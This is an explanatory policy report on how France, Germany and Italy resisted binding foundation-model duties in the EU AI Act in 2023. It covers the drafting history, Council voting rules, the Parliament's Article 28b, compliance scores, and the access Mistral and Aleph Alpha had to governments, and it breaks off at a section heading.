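# French, German and Italian opposition to foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act, and what followed

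## The dispute and the background needed to follow it

In a joint paper of 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked the European Union to keep binding obligations on foundation models out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then in its last weeks of negotiation. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many different tasks. The paper proposed that developers follow a code of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Two start-ups that build such models, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, feared that the planned rules would hold them back against American and Chinese competitors. The European Parliament wanted the law itself to include rules on foundation models, according to *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* from the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

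### Foundation models and a law built on uses

GPT-3.5, the model that powered OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT at its release in November 2022, is a familiar example of a foundation model. Member-state governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union. The Council's working definition in autumn 2023, which the law firm Taylor Wessing reproduced, covered a large model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as generating text, images, video or computer code. The Council distinguished a model, such as GPT-3.5, from a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, which is the product a customer uses. A system may contain a model, but it adds ordinary software and an interface. In a compromise draft of 19 November, the European Commission, the EU's executive, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which means roughly the same thing and is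 also the term in the final Act.

The Commission wrote its first draft in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and sorted AI systems by purpose. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes the categories. The draft banned a few purposes, such as social scoring on behalf of public authorities. Others, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the running of critical infrastructure, counted as high-risk and carried a long list of duties. Chatbots and deepfakes only had to be recognisable as such, and everything else was free of obligations.

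A regulator has to know a product's intended purpose to place it in this scheme. A foundation model has no single intended purpose, unlike a program that ranks job applicants. Arda gives the example of one model that can write either a harmless recipe or propaganda. If the law applies only once a company puts the model to a high-risk use, the duties fall on that company, which may be a small firm that bought access to the model and knows little about how the developer trained it.

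In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) put the case for rules on the model itself: a model acquires its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application shows all of them. For example, if a model can give real help with a cyber-attack, a firm that turns it into a customer-service assistant did not create that ability and may be unable to remove it.

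The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the models themselves. According to Taylor Wessing, critics of the planned rules on foundation models also complained of a "regulation within regulation" that would undercut the Act's principle of matching duties to risk. The governments' argument is strongest when the harm depends on context, as it does in hiring or lending, and much weaker for abilities that are dangerous almost regardless of who uses them.

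### Three kinds of rule

Much of the confusion about the 2023 dispute comes from treating all AI regulation as the same. A use-based rule applies to a particular application of AI. For example, the Act requires anyone who supplies software for screening job applicants to manage its risks, check its data, keep records and provide for human oversight, whatever model the software uses.

Duties on model developers apply before anyone has settled on a use for the model. They can cover documentation, testing and risk reduction. Under Article 55 of the final Act, for instance, the developer of a model in the law's upper tier must test it adversarially, which means having people or programs try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

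A capability limit is a rule that forbids or caps what an AI system is able to do, regardless of how it is used. States have enacted few such rules, so the clearest example is a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to stop AI capabilities from advancing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. To comply, a developer would have to refrain from building the system, however well it documented its work.

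The 2023 dispute was about duties on model developers, not capability limits. According to Taylor Wessing, the Council's Spanish chair proposed on 5 November that all developers of foundation models supply technical documentation on performance and limits, and show that they respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. A company that met these duties could train a model of any capability.

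The final law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer who passes this threshold takes on more duties but may still release the model.

Developer duties and capability limits can overlap, because a duty to reduce risk can become a duty to stop if the risk does not fall. Schwab and colleagues find such a duty in the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, in the part on models that escape human control. In autumn 2023, however, the negotiators were arguing over paperwork, tests and audits, and whether the law should require them at all.

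German ministers described the choice as one between regulating uses and regulating technology. Volker Wissing, then minister for digital affairs, told Reuters in an interview that he wanted to "regulate the applications and not the technology", according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). In the terms used above, he accepted use-based rules, rejected binding duties on developers and did not address capability limits.

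Most governments outside the EU have not gone further than this. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidelines and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to July 2026 and found 136 provisions on testing or verifying general-purpose AI. Only six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 in the EU, and an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law. (The paper's abstract credits only the EU with such a provision.) The twenty jurisdictions prohibit uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities. France, Germany and Italy were therefore resisting a kind of rule that is still rare, and their position looks unusual mainly because the EU was about to adopt one.

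### How an EU law is made

The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest form of EU law. It binds companies as well as governments, and no national parliament has to pass anything to bring it into force, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. A government that dislikes a regulation has to change it during the negotiations, because it cannot write a milder national version later.

Only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The proposal then goes to the directly elected Parliament and to the Council, where one minister represents each member state. Each works out its own position, and neither can pass the law without the other. The Council agreed its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and the Parliament did so in June 2023.

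Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a compromise in private meetings called trilogues. Any text they agree on is provisional until both the Parliament and the Council approve it. In practice, trilogues settle the wording, so an objection raised during one can have more effect than a speech in the chamber.

One member state chairs the Council for six months at a time, and this rotating presidency speaks for all 27 governments in the trilogues. Spain held it in the second half of 2023. The Spanish negotiators could offer the Parliament only what they expected the other governments to support, so they had much less to offer after three large states changed their minds in November. They were also short of time. The last planned trilogue was on 6 December, Belgium would take the chair in January, and the European elections of June 2024 would replace the Parliament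 they were bargaining with.

### Why three governments were not quite enough

The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority. Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states, which means 15 of 27, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but a blocking minority must include at least four states, so that the biggest countries cannot do it by themselves.

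At the start of 2023 Germany had 84.4 million inhabitants, France 68.2 million and Italy 59.0 million, out of 448.8 million in the EU, according to Eurostat figures reprinted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU Member States’ population estimates, 2024* (2025). Together the three had 211.6 million people, or just over 47% of the total. Eurostat's *Population and population change statistics* also gives 47% for the start of 2024. The three exceeded the roughly 157 million people needed for a blocking minority by some 54 million, but they still needed a fourth government to join them.

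If only three states vote against a proposal, the 24 in favour are enough to pass it even if they hold less than 65% of the population, according to the Council of the European Union's explanatory page *Qualified majority*. France, Germany and Italy could therefore have been outvoted only if every other government voted yes. Because an abstention counts as a vote against, even Malta, with 542,000 people, could have completed the blocking minority by abstaining.

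Some of the reporting at the time was therefore a little too strong. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) concluded on 21 November that, with the three countries opposed, the Council would foreseeably have no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models. Blocking the majority required at least one more state to oppose the text or abstain, which was reasonable to expect. Taylor Wessing named Germany, France and Italy "in particular" among the objectors, which suggests there were others, though it did not identify them.

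France, Germany and Italy also had something to lose. Ministers vote on a law as a whole, so the three could not have used a blocking minority to remove only the chapter on foundation models. They would have had to block the entire AI Act, including the use-based rules they supported. Their real leverage was in the negotiations, because the presidency did not know whether they would go that far.

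### Champions, middle powers and the lesson drawn from 2023

A national champion is a domestic company that a government favours to compete in a strategic industry. The government may help it with money, public contracts, diplomacy or sympathetic rules. Writers on the dispute regularly describe Mistral and Aleph Alpha as national champions.

"Middle power" is harder to define. Scholars of international relations have classed states by military and economic strength, by regional influence, by their conduct in international institutions and by how their diplomats describe them, and Schwab and colleagues report that the term has no settled definition. France, with nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, would rank above a middle power by several of these measures. People who write about AI use the term more narrowly, for advanced economies other than the United States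 and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that such states cannot match those two across the whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications.

Schwab and colleagues classify jurisdictions by whether they have a developer at the frontier, which they set at 10^26 operations of training compute. France is a borderline case on that test because Mistral trains general-purpose models, but by outside estimates none of them had crossed the threshold by July 2026. This report uses the term for any state with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China, so it includes France, Germany and Italy.

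People often conclude from November 2023 that middle powers hoping for their own AI champions will resist limits on AI capabilities. Arda comes closest to saying this in print, writing that the three governments opposed regulation of foundation models "essentially to protect the European AI champions" Mistral and Aleph Alpha. His argument draws on a political science theory that member states try to block, delay or rewrite an EU law in Brussels when they expect it to be expensive at home. Arda worked from legislative texts and published commentary, so he inferred the motive from what the companies lobbied for and what the governments then did.

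*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) makes a narrower claim, based on a press report, that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. France and Germany argued during the talks that home-grown companies like Mistral would suffer, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

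This dispute involved three governments and one set of developer duties. Extending its general lesson to capability limits is more doubtful than extending it to other middle powers. A government that rejects compulsory documentation would not necessarily reject a cap on capabilities. Documentation burdens every developer, whereas a cap set well above the level of Mistral's models would at first have bound only its American and Chinese competitors. A government that cared only about its national champion might therefore prefer the cap.

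Leicht reaches a similar conclusion by considering national interest in general. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that these governments have little leverage over American and Chinese developers, fear retaliation from Washington, and see no reason to use their limited influence to restrain AI for the whole world's benefit. He does not discuss the events of 2023, and his argument does not depend on champions. If he is right, a middle power with no AI company to protect should be just as reluctant as France, whereas it should be more willing if the hope for a champion is what matters. Italy is a relevant case because it signed the joint paper although neither of the two start-ups was Italian.

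## How foundation models entered the draft law, April 2021 to June 2023

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no provisions on general-purpose AI. According to Taylor Wessing, the general public was not yet widely aware of such models. The law's design was at least as important a reason for the omission, because most of its duties depended on what a product was for.

### Why the Commission's proposal left them out

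The Commission defined an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A provider that named a high-risk purpose in these documents took on the Act's heaviest duties. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) lists these duties as risk management, governance of the training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

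A developer that named no high-risk purpose for its language model would have none of these duties, which would instead fall on any customer that used the model for such a purpose. Few people were discussing the problem in April 2021. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" later that year, and Taylor Wessing dates the first calls to regulate such models to August.

### Slovenia leaves general-purpose AI out, France brings it in

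Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021. On 29 November it circulated the first partial compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which turned the gap into an explicit exemption. The compromise added a line to the definition of intended purpose so that general-purpose AI systems would never count as having one. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself trigger any duty in the Act, whether or not the system was open source. Anyone who put it to a regulated use under their own name, or built it into a regulated product, would become the provider and take on the duties. Under a recital, an explanatory paragraph with no binding force of its own, the original developer should cooperate with the new provider "as appropriate".

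German ministers would argue for much the same arrangement two years later.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Council's approach to general-purpose systems. On 13 May it circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. They covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, which general-purpose systems lacked, so the French drafters specified that these references should be read as meaning the system's possible high-risk uses.

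The provider of such a system would have had to manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, give users instructions, and meet the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. France left out record-keeping and human oversight, which depend heavily on the setting in which a customer uses the system. The provider would also have had to check its own compliance, keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years, and give companies further down the supply chain the information they needed to comply.

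Under Article 4c, a provider could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A second exemption covered every micro, small and medium-sized enterprise.

The French presidency gave its reasons in a progress report dated 16 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It wanted to distribute responsibilities fairly and create a level playing field between the companies that make general-purpose systems and those that build high-risk products on them. The same report describes how France, while extending the Act to general-purpose AI, made the requirements for high-risk systems less burdensome.

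While holding the Council presidency, France proposed binding duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, eighteen months before it signed a joint paper opposing them. This makes it hard to argue that the French government had always objected to such rules on principle. The proposal is weaker evidence of what the government itself wanted, because a presidency drafts on behalf of all the member states and needs wording that most of them can accept. The draft also regulated systems according to their possible high-risk uses, whereas the rules under discussion in 2023 applied to the models themselves.

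The French text exempted smaller companies, and a company like Mistral would almost certainly have qualified. Mistral was founded in May 2023 and had eighteen employees later that year, while the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise allows up to 249, with limits on turnover or assets. France could therefore have consistently supported the 2022 draft, which would have applied mainly to large American developers, and opposed a later one that also covered its own start-up. That would not fully explain the joint paper, because France could have asked for the exemption back but instead asked for no binding obligations on anyone.

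### The Council position of December 2022

The Czech Republic chaired the Council from July 2022 and produced three more drafts. Its final text is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November. On paper, it went further than the French version by applying the whole chapter of high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, including the record-keeping and human oversight that France had left out.

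However, none of these requirements would have applied straight away, because the governments had put off deciding what they would involve for general-purpose AI. The Commission first had to adopt implementing acts, detailed rules made under an existing law, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. It would consult, assess the likely effects, and then specify how to adapt each requirement to general-purpose AI. According to the cover note for ministers, this procedure would let the member states "keep the final say", since national representatives vote on implementing acts in a committee. The Parliament has no vote there.

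Industry associations objected to both parts of this. Bitkom (2022), which represents Germany's digital industry, called it inappropriate to leave such a central question to the EU's administration, given the possible consequences for companies. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. European businesses were making the joint paper's argument a year before the three governments did.

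The governments themselves were not yet making this argument. On 18 November 2022 the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the Czech text to ministers without changes, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. France, Germany and Italy took part in that decision. They may have disliked particular clauses, and the delay made the text easier to accept, but none stopped the Council from endorsing binding duties in principle.

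### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the ambassadors had settled the text and six days before ministers adopted it. The Council position therefore reflects what governments thought about general-purpose AI before the public had tried it.

The Council's drafters had pictured a general-purpose system mainly as something another company would build into its own product, with functions such as image and speech recognition, pattern detection and translation. ChatGPT, however, was offered directly to the public. The drafts did not count people as regulated "users" when they acted in a personal capacity, for example by asking a chatbot about a medical symptom. Because there was no second company to declare a purpose, a law that relied on intended purposes barely applied to such an exchange. The Council's "may be used" test could have covered OpenAI, but only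 once the Commission had written the implementing acts.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the question urgent. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* gives a useful account of the debate, but the organisation is not neutral, since it campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. By March 2023 the two MEPs leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed to classify as high-risk any AI system that could produce complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

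The Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all such systems as high-risk. It created a separate category for foundation models, with duties that did not depend on high-risk use.

### American companies' lobbying of the Parliament

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes that change largely to lobbying by American technology companies. It counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023. Of these, 185, or two-thirds, were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. About one in ten of the 2023 meetings were with civil society groups.

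The figures come from Parltrack, a project that collects data on the Parliament's work. On 12 October 2023 it gathered the records of 51,846 lobby meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as about AI if its title or the related file mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. They used public information to sort the lobbyists into types, such as industry, trade association, civil society and academia.

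Both headline numbers therefore cover the period up to October, not just up to the June vote. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before the vote, but the organisation does not say how many of those were with industry. The 185 also include European companies. The count includes only meetings that MEPs registered with a recognisable title, so the real number of contacts was probably higher.

American firms stand out more clearly in the ranking of individual lobbyists. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings, and OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache's proposal was under discussion. MEPs registered 67 meetings that month, including seven with the Chamber and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

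There is much less evidence of what the lobbyists said. MEPs, unlike the Commission, do not have to release records of their meetings under freedom-of-information rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had asked for "flexibility" and that Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments. According to minutes the organisation obtained, Microsoft asked the Commission at a meeting in March 2023 for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Volker Wissing used almost the same formula that autumn to defend the German position. European business groups had been saying much the same, so he may not have got it from Microsoft.

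The effect of the lobbying is less clear than Corporate Europe Observatory suggests. The Parliament abandoned the broad high-risk label soon after the meetings peaked, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, thought the replacement covered general-purpose systems much less fully. But conservative MEPs had also opposed the label, and the Parliament went on to regulate the technology itself, against the companies' clearest request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would try to comply and would leave the EU if it could not, a threat he later withdrew.

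### Article 28b, duty by duty

In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) counted 22 requirements for foundation-model developers in the text that the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The core of them was a new Article 28b. It covered every foundation model, including open-source ones, and developers had to comply before putting a model on the market. Its main duties were these:

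- Developers had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to show that they had done so through design, testing and analysis, for instance with the help of independent experts, and to document the risks that remained.
- They could train only on datasets under suitable governance, which meant examining whether the sources were appropriate and looking for bias.
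- They had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and to test for them during development.
- They had to follow standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and build models so that energy consumption could be measured.
- They had to write technical documentation and clear instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own obligations under the Act.
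- They had to register the model in an EU database. The entry would describe the data sources, the computing power used in training, results on benchmarks, and any risks left unmitigated, with the reason.

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

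The duty on performance and safety came closest to limiting the model itself, since a developer that couldn't meet it would in principle have to keep the model off the market. But "appropriate" levels were left for later standards and regulators to define, and Article 28b did not limit what a model could do.

For European start-ups, the most important difference from the French draft was that Article 28b had no exemption for smaller companies, so a new firm with a few employees would have had the same duties as Google.

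### How existing models compared with the draft

Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, published their comparison the day after the vote. They selected the 12 of the 22 requirements that outsiders could judge from public information and wrote a 0-to-4 scale for each. The two lead authors separately scored the flagship models of ten developers, then settled their differences in discussion with their co-authors. Their separate scores agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

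The highest possible total was 48. Tech Brew (2023), The Decoder and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) between them reported totals for seven of the ten developers.

| Developer and model | Points out of 48 | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face/BigScience, BLOOM | 36 | 75% |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX | 29 | 60% |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 27 | 56% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 25 | 52% |
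| Meta, LLaMA | 21 | 44% |
| Anthropic, Claude | 7 | 15% |
| Aleph Alpha, Luminous | 5 | 10% |

Most developers scored poorly on copyrighted training data, energy use, risk handling, and testing. Developers with openly released models disclosed far more about data and computing power, and EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points in those areas. Scores on deployment duties were higher among developers that kept control of their models, including Google, which earned 11 of 12 points.

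Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was within reach, noting that a developer matching the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on every requirement would reach 42 points. This only partly supports their conclusion, because it combines the scores of a closed developer and an open one, and they wrote that openness makes some deployment duties harder to meet. They also acknowledged that the ten requirements they left out included some of the most demanding, so the scores understate the difficulty of full compliance. They based the scoring scales on their own reading of the draft, which did not define its terms precisely.

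Aleph Alpha came last with five points, so it would have had more to change than any other developer in the table. Its score does not mean that its model was more dangerous than the others, since most of the 12 requirements concerned disclosure, and Anthropic scored only two points more. (Mistral, founded a month earlier, was not in the study.) Bommasani and colleagues thought that much of the missing work was minor compared with building a model. European executives disagreed in an open letter later that June, complaining of disproportionate compliance costs. The Stanford scores do not show who was right, because the study measured what developers disclosed, not what it would cost them to disclose more.

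## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their access to governments in 2023

Mistral had existed for less than seven weeks when the Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023. Aleph Alpha already had a family of language models, but scored only five points out of 48 in a comparison that Stanford researchers published the next day. Both were far smaller than the American companies they hoped to compete with. That year, the French president invited Mistral to dinner and the German chancellor met Aleph Alpha.

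### The two companies

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, founded the company with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. In 2026 he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry that they founded it on 28 April 2023, according to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Other accounts put the launch in May. Mensch had worked at Google's DeepMind and the other two at Meta, where Lample helped to create the LLaMA models, according to ActuIA's *Mistral AI*.

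Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's founders had become convinced, while working at large American companies, that an oligopoly was forming, and that they started Mistral to counter it. They had about fifteen people with them in France and England, most of them researchers. They first had to show that they could train a language model. They released the model openly, so that anyone could modify it and run it anywhere, which Mensch described as a way of displacing established companies. The Parliament's Article 28b would have applied to such a model despite its open release.

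Mistral raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and the sum was a record for a French company's first round. The story of that round comes from Océane Herrero's investigation, published in Politico in September 2026, which mitk.am carried in Armenian and 24 Chasa's *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI* retold in Bulgarian. One of the first investors was Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Its deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, recalled that the bank was already thinking about sovereignty in AI and knew that Mistral's founders were among the only few hundred credible specialists in the world at the time.

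The French state therefore had a financial interest in Mistral from the start. It still held an indirect stake in November 2026, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).

Three of Mistral's private backers were leading figures in French business: the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, and Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve and Charles Gorintin, two founders of the insurance start-up Alan. They wanted a European AI giant, so they used their networks to look for the most promising French researchers and brought Mensch, Lample and Lacroix together. Samuelian-Werve became a "co-founding advisor" and board member, and called Mistral "strategically important in Europe", according to Fortune (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory notes that another major investor, the American former head of Google Eric Schmidt, had long argued against EU regulation of AI.

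Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha after selling an earlier company to Apple and working there. Its models were called Luminous. In April 2023 the German economy ministry put the company's venture capital at €28 million. By November Aleph Alpha had announced investment that Corporate Europe Observatory puts at $500 million. That figure does not separate share purchases from other commitments, such as research funding or orders, so it is a poor guide to how much the company could spend on training models.

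Most of Aleph Alpha's investors were European, although Hewlett Packard had recently joined them. Oracle supplied its cloud infrastructure, and Nvidia and Hewlett Packard supplied its hardware. Both Aleph Alpha and Mistral offered Europe a way to depend less on the United States while themselves depending on American suppliers, investors or experience.

### Why the German economy ministry was worried

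On 18 April 2023, ten days before Mistral was founded, officials at the German economy ministry (BMWK) finished a briefing for two of its state secretaries, who were about to hold a video conference with company executives. The briefing, *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), shows unusually directly what the ministry feared before the dispute over foundation models intensified.

The officials reported that 73% of large AI models since 2017 had come from the United States and 15% from China. They compared Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI with Aleph Alpha's €28 million. They put private investment in 2022 at $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China, $4 billion in the United Kingdom and $2 billion in Germany.

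The officials argued from these figures that Germany and Europe could miss the chance to build foundation models and become increasingly dependent on American ones. German firms would then lose part of the value they created and have to share data, including commercially sensitive data, with foreign suppliers. Switching suppliers would be hard because each supplier's model was proprietary. Researchers trained in Germany might also leave. The ministry's suggested closing remarks for the state secretaries included the fear that German firms would end up merely using the products of large American corporations, "die dann die Regeln setzen" (which then set the rules).

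The officials thought there was still time. The "Window of Opportunity" was open, they wrote in English, but it would close.

The 73% figure came from a feasibility study for a German large-model project called LEAM. The KI-Bundesverband, the German AI industry's association, had presented the study, and the ministry had helped pay for it. The association was also due to open the conference by explaining the economic potential of large models. The ministry's view of the problem came largely from the industry that would benefit from a solution. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and few people in 2023 doubted that American companies were ahead.

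The study also recommended public co-funding. The officials doubted that the budget had room for it, and advised the state secretaries not to mention a state contribution unless someone else brought it up. Their immediate aim was to persuade the boards of large German companies to invest. In another internal memo that month, the ministry recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because AI was getting so much media coverage, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

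The briefing mentions the AI Act only once, as a reason for Germany to have its own models. Without them, the officials wrote, Germany would have less influence over the models' quality, their language and how they handled regulatory requirements. They did not ask for lighter rules. The briefing shows that the ministry wanted a domestic developer before Aleph Alpha's recorded series of meetings began in June, but not that it had already decided to oppose duties on foundation models. A company that asked Berlin to oppose such duties would, however, have found officials already worried about its survival.

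### Cédric O's move from minister to Mistral

According to mitk.am, when the Alan founders reached an agreement with Mistral's three researchers, they also recruited Cédric O, an early supporter of Emmanuel Macron, to build relations with the state.

O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, and was then secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records that Philippe Latombe, who chaired the 2026 parliamentary inquiry, set out these dates before O testified on 13 May. O told the inquiry that he had closed the negotiations on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two earlier EU laws on online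 platforms.

France has an independent authority, the HATVP, that checks whether former ministers' private jobs create conflicts of interest. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies. The organisation also says his Mistral shares have reportedly earned him €23 million, but it doesn't say whether he sold any or they only rose in value.

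A ban on technology shares seems to conflict with Latombe's statement that O became a shareholder in Mistral less than a year after leaving office. This does not prove a breach, which would depend on the authority's exact conditions and how long they lasted. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes neither. As the organisation describes it, the lobbying ban covered the French government but not the EU institutions in Brussels, where O was also active.

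O's critics also complained that he had changed his mind. At a technology conference in New York in 2022, while still in office, he said "we need more regulation", and that he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States to get it. A year later he was saying that the AI Act's rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive". Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur of the 2026 inquiry, suggested to him that his position had shifted as the law developed. O replied under oath that it had not changed "d'un iota". He said that he had always thought Europe's attitude to innovation was a serious problem, and that the provisions he objected to had appeared only in September 2023.

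The date is wrong, because the Parliament adopted Article 28b in June 2023 and O helped start an open letter against its rules for foundation models that same month. His claim to consistency is better supported. A minister can want more regulation of AI and still oppose rules on the underlying technology, and in 2026 O still supported strict duties for high-risk uses. He regretted that the EU was postponing some of them, including those for products aimed at children, which would apply to his new company.

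O's time in office is harder to reconcile with his account. France circulated its draft duties for makers of general-purpose AI on 13 May 2022, the month he left government, while he was still responsible for digital affairs. The draft exempted smaller companies, which may explain why he could accept it and not Article 28b. But it is hard to see how he could have thought duties on developers were an entirely new idea in 2023.

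### Dinner at the Élysée and a seat on the AI committee

Three campaign groups supplied most of the public evidence about the two companies' access. Corpwatchers (2024) presents it as joint research by the Observatoire des multinationales in France, LobbyControl in Germany and Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, which published their accounts in French, German and English. The English version credits the French and German groups with documenting the access. A claim that appears in all three languages therefore has one origin and should be counted once.

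President Macron invited Mistral and another French AI company, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, wrote on Twitter that, for the first time, he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on that" the next.

Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the dinner "seems to have been highly effective" in shaping the French position. Polu's message shows that at least one guest thought the president had listened to him. But the part the organisation quotes does not identify the announcement or mention the AI Act, and he might as easily have raised research funding, computing power or visas as regulation. The message also came from Dust, so it is at best indirect evidence of what Mistral achieved.

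At VivaTech 2023, a large annual technology fair, Mensch appeared with Macron on the main stage and asked him how France and Europe would allow European champions to emerge and make sure that AI regulation did not hold back innovation, according to mitk.am. Macron was already calling for European autonomy in technology, so he probably did not need much persuading about European champions.

A few months later, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne's office set up a committee of experts to help develop a French AI strategy. Mensch and O both had seats, although Mistral had fewer than twenty employees. Other members included Gaël Varoquaux, a public researcher who had supervised Mensch's doctorate, the economist Philippe Aghion, Yann LeCun of Meta, and representatives of Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes. Through the committee, Mistral had regular contact with people close to the government, but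 so did its American competitors Meta and Google. The committee had no role in the EU negotiations.

French senators criticised O's position as a conflict of interest, Corporate Europe Observatory reports.

Mistral had access in Brussels too. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, to discuss generative AI. Such a meeting was normal for a large company but less usual for one so new. By autumn 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. In a March 2024 article, the organisation gave a lower corporate share for the year, 78%, without explaining the difference.

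Herrero's investigation also covers events after 2023. According to Lautier, in *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?*, she drew on about a dozen accounts from officials and people in the French technology sector, and Mistral declined to answer her questions. Her sources attributed much of the company's rise to its relationship with Macron. In the most striking example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in June 2025 that Macron had offered to telephone large French companies on Mistral's behalf. Huang said this with Macron on stage, which makes it much better evidence of presidential help than Polu's message. But it concerns customers for a computing project and came long after the negotiators had settled the AI Act. Lautier also cautions that political support cannot explain all of Mistral's commercial success.

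### Aleph Alpha's meetings in Berlin

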